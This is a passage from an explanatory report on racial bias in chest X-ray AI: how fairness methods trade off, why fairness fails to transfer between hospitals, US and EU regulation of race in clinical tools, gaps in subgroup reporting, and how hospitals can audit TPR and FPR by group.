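None of the methods did better for the worst-served group than training the model on equal numbers of examples from each group. For three of the equalized-odds methods, the researchers gradually increased the weight on equality. The gaps in TPR and FPR shrank to zero, but only at weights that substantially lowered the AUC and worsened calibration. Performance fell for every group, and any rise in TPR came with a corresponding drop in specificity.

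The study covers only methods that act during training and leaves threshold adjustment for later work. Pham and colleagues (2026) partly tested such adjustment with thresholds for rare findings that protected the worst-served group but kept one cut-off for all patients. These thresholds reduced missed cases in that group and tripled the alerts.

Yang and colleagues (2024) were more optimistic about models used at the hospital whose data trained them. They trained 3,456 models on MIMIC-CXR, covering four labels, four ways of grouping patients, six training methods, 12 settings and three random seeds. For an enlarged heart, ordinary models' miss rates differed by 20 percentage points between patients aged 18 to 40 and patients over 80. GroupDRO and DANN, which trains the network to discard information about the group, closed that gap with a similar AUC.

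The two studies probably disagree in part because they measured different things. Zhang and colleagues tried to equalize both error rates, whereas Yang and colleagues judged each model by one, the rate of missed disease. Shifting a group's operating point can close a gap in one rate without lowering AUC, but it can worsen other measures. Among the "no finding" models, those with smaller racial gaps in FPR tended to have larger racial gaps in calibration (correlation −0.64), as expected when the two goals conflict.

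### Fair at one hospital, unfair at the next

Yang and colleagues then tested the Boston models on images from five other collections, in the US, Spain and Vietnam. Models with a high AUC in Boston generally had a high AUC elsewhere, but fairness in Boston was a less reliable guide to fairness elsewhere. For each of the 16 combinations of label and patient characteristic, they calculated the correlation across models between the gap in Boston and the gap on the new data. The correlation was negative in five combinations, so that fairer models in Boston tended to be less fair elsewhere, and weakly positive in three. It ranged from −0.50, for pneumothorax and the combination of sex and race, to 0.98, for effusion and age.

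The researchers chose the F1 threshold separately for each dataset, so an outdated threshold is unlikely to be the explanation. They attribute the change to the move to a new hospital, which affected some groups more than others. One "no finding" model trained at Stanford had almost the same FPR for men and women there, but in Boston its FPR rose by 3.9 points for women and 0.8 points for men.

Among the outside collections, only CheXpert records race. The evidence on whether racial fairness transfers therefore comes from one pair of hospitals and is thinner than the number of models suggests.

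A developer usually has no data from the hospitals that will buy the model, so Yang and colleagues also tested eight rules for choosing a model using only the Boston data. They compared each choice with the fairest model on the new data, over 42 combinations of dataset, label and characteristic. Choosing the model that encoded the least information about the patient's group led to smaller gaps on the new data than choosing the one with the smallest gap in Boston. DANN did best among the training methods.

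They report a p-value of about 10⁻⁹³ for the comparison of rules. A rank test on 42 values per rule cannot produce a p-value below about 10⁻²⁴, so theirs probably comes from comparing bootstrap samples and overstates the certainty. The direction of the result is plausible, since a model that relies on race may pick up a pattern that holds in only one city. But it fits poorly with Kim and colleagues' finding that a model's reliance on race did not predict its racial gap in AUC. A buyer would do better to measure the gaps on local patients than to rely on either rule.

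### Race as an input in medicine and law

Group-specific thresholds arrived as medicine was moving away from using race in clinical tools. Some equations for kidney function gave a Black patient a healthier estimate than a white patient with the same blood test result, which could delay treatment. According to the National Law Review, the civil rights office of the US health department named these equations as a possible source of racial bias. KFF's *The Movement to Remove Race From Clinical Decision-Making Tools* (2026) reports that more specialties and institutions have turned away from tools like these in recent years.

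A separate threshold is the same kind of adjustment in form, since it adds a fixed amount to the scores of patients recorded as one race. Critics can fairly object that race stands in for things such as income, housing and access to doctors, which differ between places and over time. Yang and colleagues make a similar point, and contrast race with sex, which is a direct cause of differences in breast cancer. Defenders can answer that an imaging threshold corrects a measured error in a particular model, and that the hospital can measure that error again next year.

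Leaving race out does not guarantee a race-blind result either, because an X-ray reveals race very well. Hardt and colleagues call this approach "fairness through unawareness" and consider it ineffective because other features can reveal the group.

The US law that applies most directly is Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, which bans discrimination by race, color, national origin, sex, age or disability in health programs that receive federal money. Section 92.210 of the 2024 rule under that law (Federal Register, 2024) covers patient care decision support tools. The law firm Crowell & Moring explains in *HHS Applies Discrimination Prohibitions to Use of Automated and Non-Automated Patient Care* that these tools include software and even paper flowcharts for triage. The HHS civil rights office has confirmed in a letter that the rule covers AI.

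The Code of Federal Regulations (2024) forbids hospitals and other covered organizations to discriminate through patient care decision support tools, in a section that AGORA reproduces as *Nondiscrimination in the use of patient care decision support tools*. These organizations must also make reasonable efforts to identify which of their tools use inputs that measure race, sex, age or the other listed characteristics, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from each tool they identify.

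The rule does not ban race as an input. A tool that looks up a patient's race or age to choose a threshold would seem to trigger both duties, but one that chooses a threshold by X-ray view or machine would not. An ordinary image classifier takes no race variable, so the duty to identify tools may not apply to it, even though the image reveals race. The general ban on discrimination still applies.

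Organizations had to comply by May 1, 2025. That spring, the American College of Radiology warned that changing priorities and a reorganization at HHS had made enforcement plans less clear. In October 2025, a federal court in Mississippi struck down the parts of the 2024 rule that extended sex discrimination to gender identity. According to an HHS notice in the Federal Register (2026), the affected provisions do not include § 92.210, and the rest of the rule remains in force. In mid-July 2026, the relevant part of the regulations still ran from § 92.201 to § 92.211, according to eCFR's *Nondiscrimination in Health Programs or Activities* (2026).

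Later that month, HHS changed its regulations under a different law, Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which bans discrimination by race, color or national origin in federally funded programs. The regulations no longer cover practices that have a discriminatory effect but no discriminatory intent, although HHS will still consider statistical disparities as evidence of intent. Paula Stannard, who directs the HHS civil rights office, said the department would not pressure doctors or hospitals "to sort people by race to satisfy a statistic."

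After this change, a gap in error rates alone no longer breaches these regulations. But the change also deleted a provision that let organizations give special consideration to race to reach groups they were not adequately serving, according to LeadingAge's *HHS Eliminates Disparate Impact Provisions from Title VI Regulations* (2026). A hospital that lowered its threshold for an underdiagnosed group can no longer cite that provision. The deletion applies only to Title VI, so § 92.210 remains in force, and the hospital would still have to show reasonable efforts to keep its race-specific threshold from discriminating. *Four Imperatives for US Health Systems Governing Racial Bias in Health Care* (Runquist, 2026) gives hospital leaders criteria for deciding when to keep race as a model variable as federal requirements narrow.

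## What regulators and reporting guidelines require, and what products disclose

The most detailed official request for results by race is a draft from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which reviews medical devices before companies can sell them. Most published evaluations of commercial products include no information about race.

### The FDA's draft guidance

FDA's draft guidance *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (January 2025) covers what manufacturers should submit for review and tell customers. FDA put the final version on the lower-priority B-list in *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026*, but on October 1, 2026, it moved the guidance to its top priorities for the next 12 months (Taylor, 2026, *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*). Even the final version will not bind manufacturers, because "should" in FDA guidance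 means a recommendation.

The draft recommends that a product's labeling, which includes its instructions, give:

- performance measures, with AUC, sensitivity and specificity among the examples, and a confidence interval for every estimate
- results for important subgroups, including race and ethnicity, and for different sites and equipment
- results at each operating point, with subgroup results "as applicable"
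- where customers can choose the operating point, a way to see which one is in use.

A manufacturer that followed all of the FDA's draft guidance would disclose each racial group's TPR and FPR at the deployed threshold. But the draft lists these measures only as examples, to be reported "as applicable", so a manufacturer could report just one AUC per group. The list does not include the difference between groups. The draft also asks how the developer set the threshold, but in the software description sent to the FDA, so the hospital may never see the answer.

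If a manufacturer makes a specific claim about a subgroup, the results for that subgroup need enough patients to support a statistically sound conclusion. Otherwise, FDA asks for "reasonable numbers of patients". A manufacturer without demographic data can instead explain why the data are missing and how it has controlled the resulting risks.

### European rules

The EU's Medical Device Regulation requires clinical evidence that a device performs as intended in its target patients. It does not require results by race or a particular measure of accuracy.

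As adopted in 2024, the EU AI Act treats AI in a medical device as high-risk if an outside body has to assess the device, which is the case for most diagnostic software. Article 13 requires a high-risk system's instructions to give its accuracy and, "when appropriate", its performance for specific groups of people. Article 10 requires developers to examine their data for bias and, under strict conditions, lets them process data on race to do so. The Act does not specify whether "performance" means error rates or AUC, and it does not require confidence intervals. Under the original timetable, these duties apply to medical devices from August 2027, but the European Commission proposed a delay in November 2025.

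### Reporting guidelines

Reporting guidelines are checklists for researchers and are binding only where a journal requires them. TRIPOD+AI (2024) covers prediction models, STARD-AI (2025) covers studies of diagnostic accuracy, and CLAIM covers AI in medical imaging.

| Document | Results by race | Error rates or AUC | Intervals |
|---|---|---|---|
| FDA draft | Yes, by name | Either; error rates at each operating point "as applicable" | Yes |
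| EU AI Act | By group "when appropriate"; race not named | Developer chooses | No |
| EU Medical Device Regulation | Not prescribed | "Performance" only | No |
| TRIPOD+AI | For key subgroups, such as sociodemographic ones | Researchers choose, and explain any threshold | Yes |
| STARD-AI | Only if the researchers assessed fairness | Counts of right and wrong calls at a stated cut-off | Yes |
| CLAIM | Groups in which the model worked best and worst | Researchers choose | Yes |

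STARD-AI is the clearest about error rates, since readers can calculate the TPR and FPR from the counts, but it does not require researchers to split those counts by race. TRIPOD+AI is the clearest about subgroups, but a study could comply by reporting only each group's AUC. Neither guideline alone ensures that readers can see racial gaps in error rates at the threshold used for patients.

### What published evaluations disclose

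Walston, Takita and colleagues (2026), in *The current state of demographic subgroup reporting for commercially available AI*, reviewed 545 published evaluations of 252 commercial radiology products.

| What the evaluation reported | Studies | Share of 545 |
|---|---|---|
| Number of patients by sex, age or race | 392 | 72% |
| Those numbers and the product's results in the same groups | 77 | 14% |
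| Number of patients by race or ethnicity | 45 | 8% |
| Those numbers and the product's results by race or ethnicity | 8 | 1.5% |

Neither newer studies nor manufacturer-funded ones were significantly more likely to report subgroup results. The search ended in November 2024, so the review cannot show whether the FDA's draft has changed anything. A single author selected the studies, which may have introduced some errors, but probably not enough to change the overall findings.

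Good overall results say little about a small group. Walston and colleagues calculate the lowest sensitivity that a group could have:

lowest sensitivity = 1 − (1 − overall sensitivity) / x

Here x is the group's share of the patients or, strictly, of the patients with the finding. The formula assumes that every missed case belongs to that group. In a typical study that reported race, 9.8% of patients were Black. At that share, a product with an overall sensitivity of 95% could have missed half of the cases among Black patients, and one with 90% could have missed all of them. These are extreme possibilities, not estimates, but the overall sensitivity can't rule them out.

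Reanalyzing the published data would not always help. Walston and colleagues judged 14 of 21 tuberculosis datasets too small to compare men and women. They calculated that detecting a difference between sensitivities of 95% and 85% would take about 139 men and 139 women with the disease. Detecting a gap half that size would take about 560 in each group.

*Scoping review of regulatory transparency in AI-based radiology software* found that official documents for products approved in Japan reported no results by age, sex or ethnicity. The documents for three products (15%) reported results for different makes of scanner.

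Researchers often lack the data to measure racial differences. Few public chest X-ray datasets record race. The same RSNA summary reports that most imaging datasets on Kaggle, a data science competition website, had no demographic information, and only one included race. Even when a dataset records race, comparing racial categories can miss gaps between ethnic groups. In one example in the summary, underdiagnosis rates often varied more between ethnic groups within a racial category than between the racial categories.

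*Johns Hopkins-FDA Team Builds Tool to Catch Hidden Bias in Medical AI* (Whitehead, July 2026) describes a tool for finding hidden bias in training data. Checking the training data may help a developer find bias early, but it cannot replace measuring the finished product's error rates at its threshold.

### Auditing a purchased product

A hospital has the most influence before it signs a contract. Runquist gives hospital leaders an equity checklist to use before buying, sample contract clauses, and a tiered approach for small hospitals and those that serve many low-income patients. For an audit by race, the most useful terms would require the vendor to provide access to every image's score, state the threshold and how it set that value, and give notice of any change to the model or threshold.

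If the software stores its scores, the hospital can calculate each group's TPR, FPR and AUC, and can test other thresholds even if it isn't allowed to use them. It can also work out a threshold that the vendor doesn't disclose. If the highest score among images classified as negative is 0.61 and the lowest among those classified as positive is 0.62, the threshold is between them. If the scores of the two groups of images overlap, the software probably uses more than one threshold, perhaps for different X-ray views, or the vendor changed the threshold while the scores were being collected.

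If the hospital has only the positive and negative calls, it can still measure each group's TPR and FPR, which give some indication of how well the software ranks patients in that group. The shared threshold alone may explain why a group has both a lower TPR and a lower FPR. But a group with a lower TPR and a higher FPR can't be on the same ROC curve as the others, so, chance aside, the software separates sick from healthy patients less well in that group.

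Missed cases are harder to find. Suppose the software called 300 of a group's 2,000 X-rays positive, and radiologists confirmed an effusion in 120 of them. If nobody checked the 1,700 negatives, the TPR would appear to be 100%. The hospital therefore has radiologists read a random fifth of the negatives, 340 images, and they find 12 effusions. That implies about 60 missed effusions in all, so the TPR is 120/180, or 67%, and the FPR is 180/1,820, or 10%. Sampling error in the estimate of 60 would by itself allow a TPR anywhere from about 54% to 78%. Reading more of the negatives would narrow this range.

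The radiologists should not see the software's output while they do this, since they might defer to it. FDA recommends the same kind of masking in manufacturers' studies.

The hospital also needs to count the images that the software rejects. FDA warns that a quality filter can improve a product's apparent accuracy by discarding difficult cases, and suggests recalculating the results with every discarded case counted as an error. Suppose two groups each have 100 X-rays with an effusion. The software rejects 4 X-rays from group A and detects the effusion in 77 of the other 96. It rejects 12 from group B and detects the effusion in 70 of the other 88. The TPR is 80% in both groups if the hospital ignores the rejected images, but 77% in group A and 70% in group B if it counts them as missed.

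### Repeating the audit

One audit is not enough, because patients, scanners and software change. FDA's final guidance *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) covers plans that let manufacturers make agreed changes to an AI device without a new submission each time. A hospital should repeat its audit after any such update. It also can't assume that the manufacturer is monitoring the device, since FDA generally does not require a monitoring plan for devices it clears as equivalent to an existing one.

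The quickest warning sign is the share of each group's images that the software classifies as positive, which the hospital can track without labels. In the normal-score example with 10% prevalence, a scanner that adds 0.3 to every score raises this share in group A from 27% to 37%. With 400 patients a month, the standard error is about 2 percentage points, so the hospital would probably notice within a month. A change in patient mix can have the same effect, so a shift doesn't prove there is a fault, but it is a reason to check a sample of images.

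Changes in the TPR take much longer to detect. For a group with 60 effusions a year, the margin of error on the TPR is about 10 points after a year. More frequent tests also produce more false alarms. A hospital that tests one gap at the 5% level every quarter for five years has a 64% chance of at least one false alarm, even if the gap is always zero. It could use a stricter level for the quarterly checks and test the pooled data at the 5% level on a date chosen in advance.

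### A model results table

The table below shows what a vendor or hospital could publish for one finding, here pleural effusion. The numbers are invented, and each patient has one X-ray. The vendor set the threshold at 0.62 to give an FPR of 20% on its validation patients at three other hospitals.

| | Group A | Group B | Group C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Patients with effusion | 600 | 150 | 20 |
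| Patients without effusion | 5,400 | 1,350 | 500 |
| TPR (95% interval) | 88% (85 to 90) | 80% (73 to 86) | 80% (58 to 92) |
| TPR difference from A, in points | – | −8.0 (−15.5 to −1.7) | −8.0 (−29.7 to 4.3) |
| FPR (95% interval) | 22% (21 to 23) | 15% (13 to 17) | 20% (17 to 24) |
| FPR difference from A, in points | – | −7.0 (−9.1 to −4.7) | −2.0 (−5.5 to 1.9) |
| AUC (95% interval) | 0.92 (0.90 to 0.94) | 0.91 (0.88 to 0.94) | 0.88 (0.78 to 0.98) |
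| AUC difference from A | – | −0.01 (−0.05 to 0.03) | −0.04 (−0.14 to 0.06) |

Each column is a racial group, and group A is the reference because it is the largest. The patient counts show how much data each rate is based on. The difference rows subtract group A's value from each group's value, so a negative TPR difference means a higher rate of missed effusions than in group A, and a negative FPR difference means a lower rate of false alarms. The intervals in these rows are for the differences.

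Group B has a lower TPR and FPR than group A but nearly the same AUC, which suggests that the shared threshold causes most of the gap. Group C has the same measured TPR gap as group B but only 20 patients with effusion. The interval for its gap runs from almost 30 points worse than group A to 4 points better, so the result is inconclusive.

A note under the table should give the software version, the dates, the source of the labels, the number of images the software rejected in each group, and the number of patients with no recorded race.
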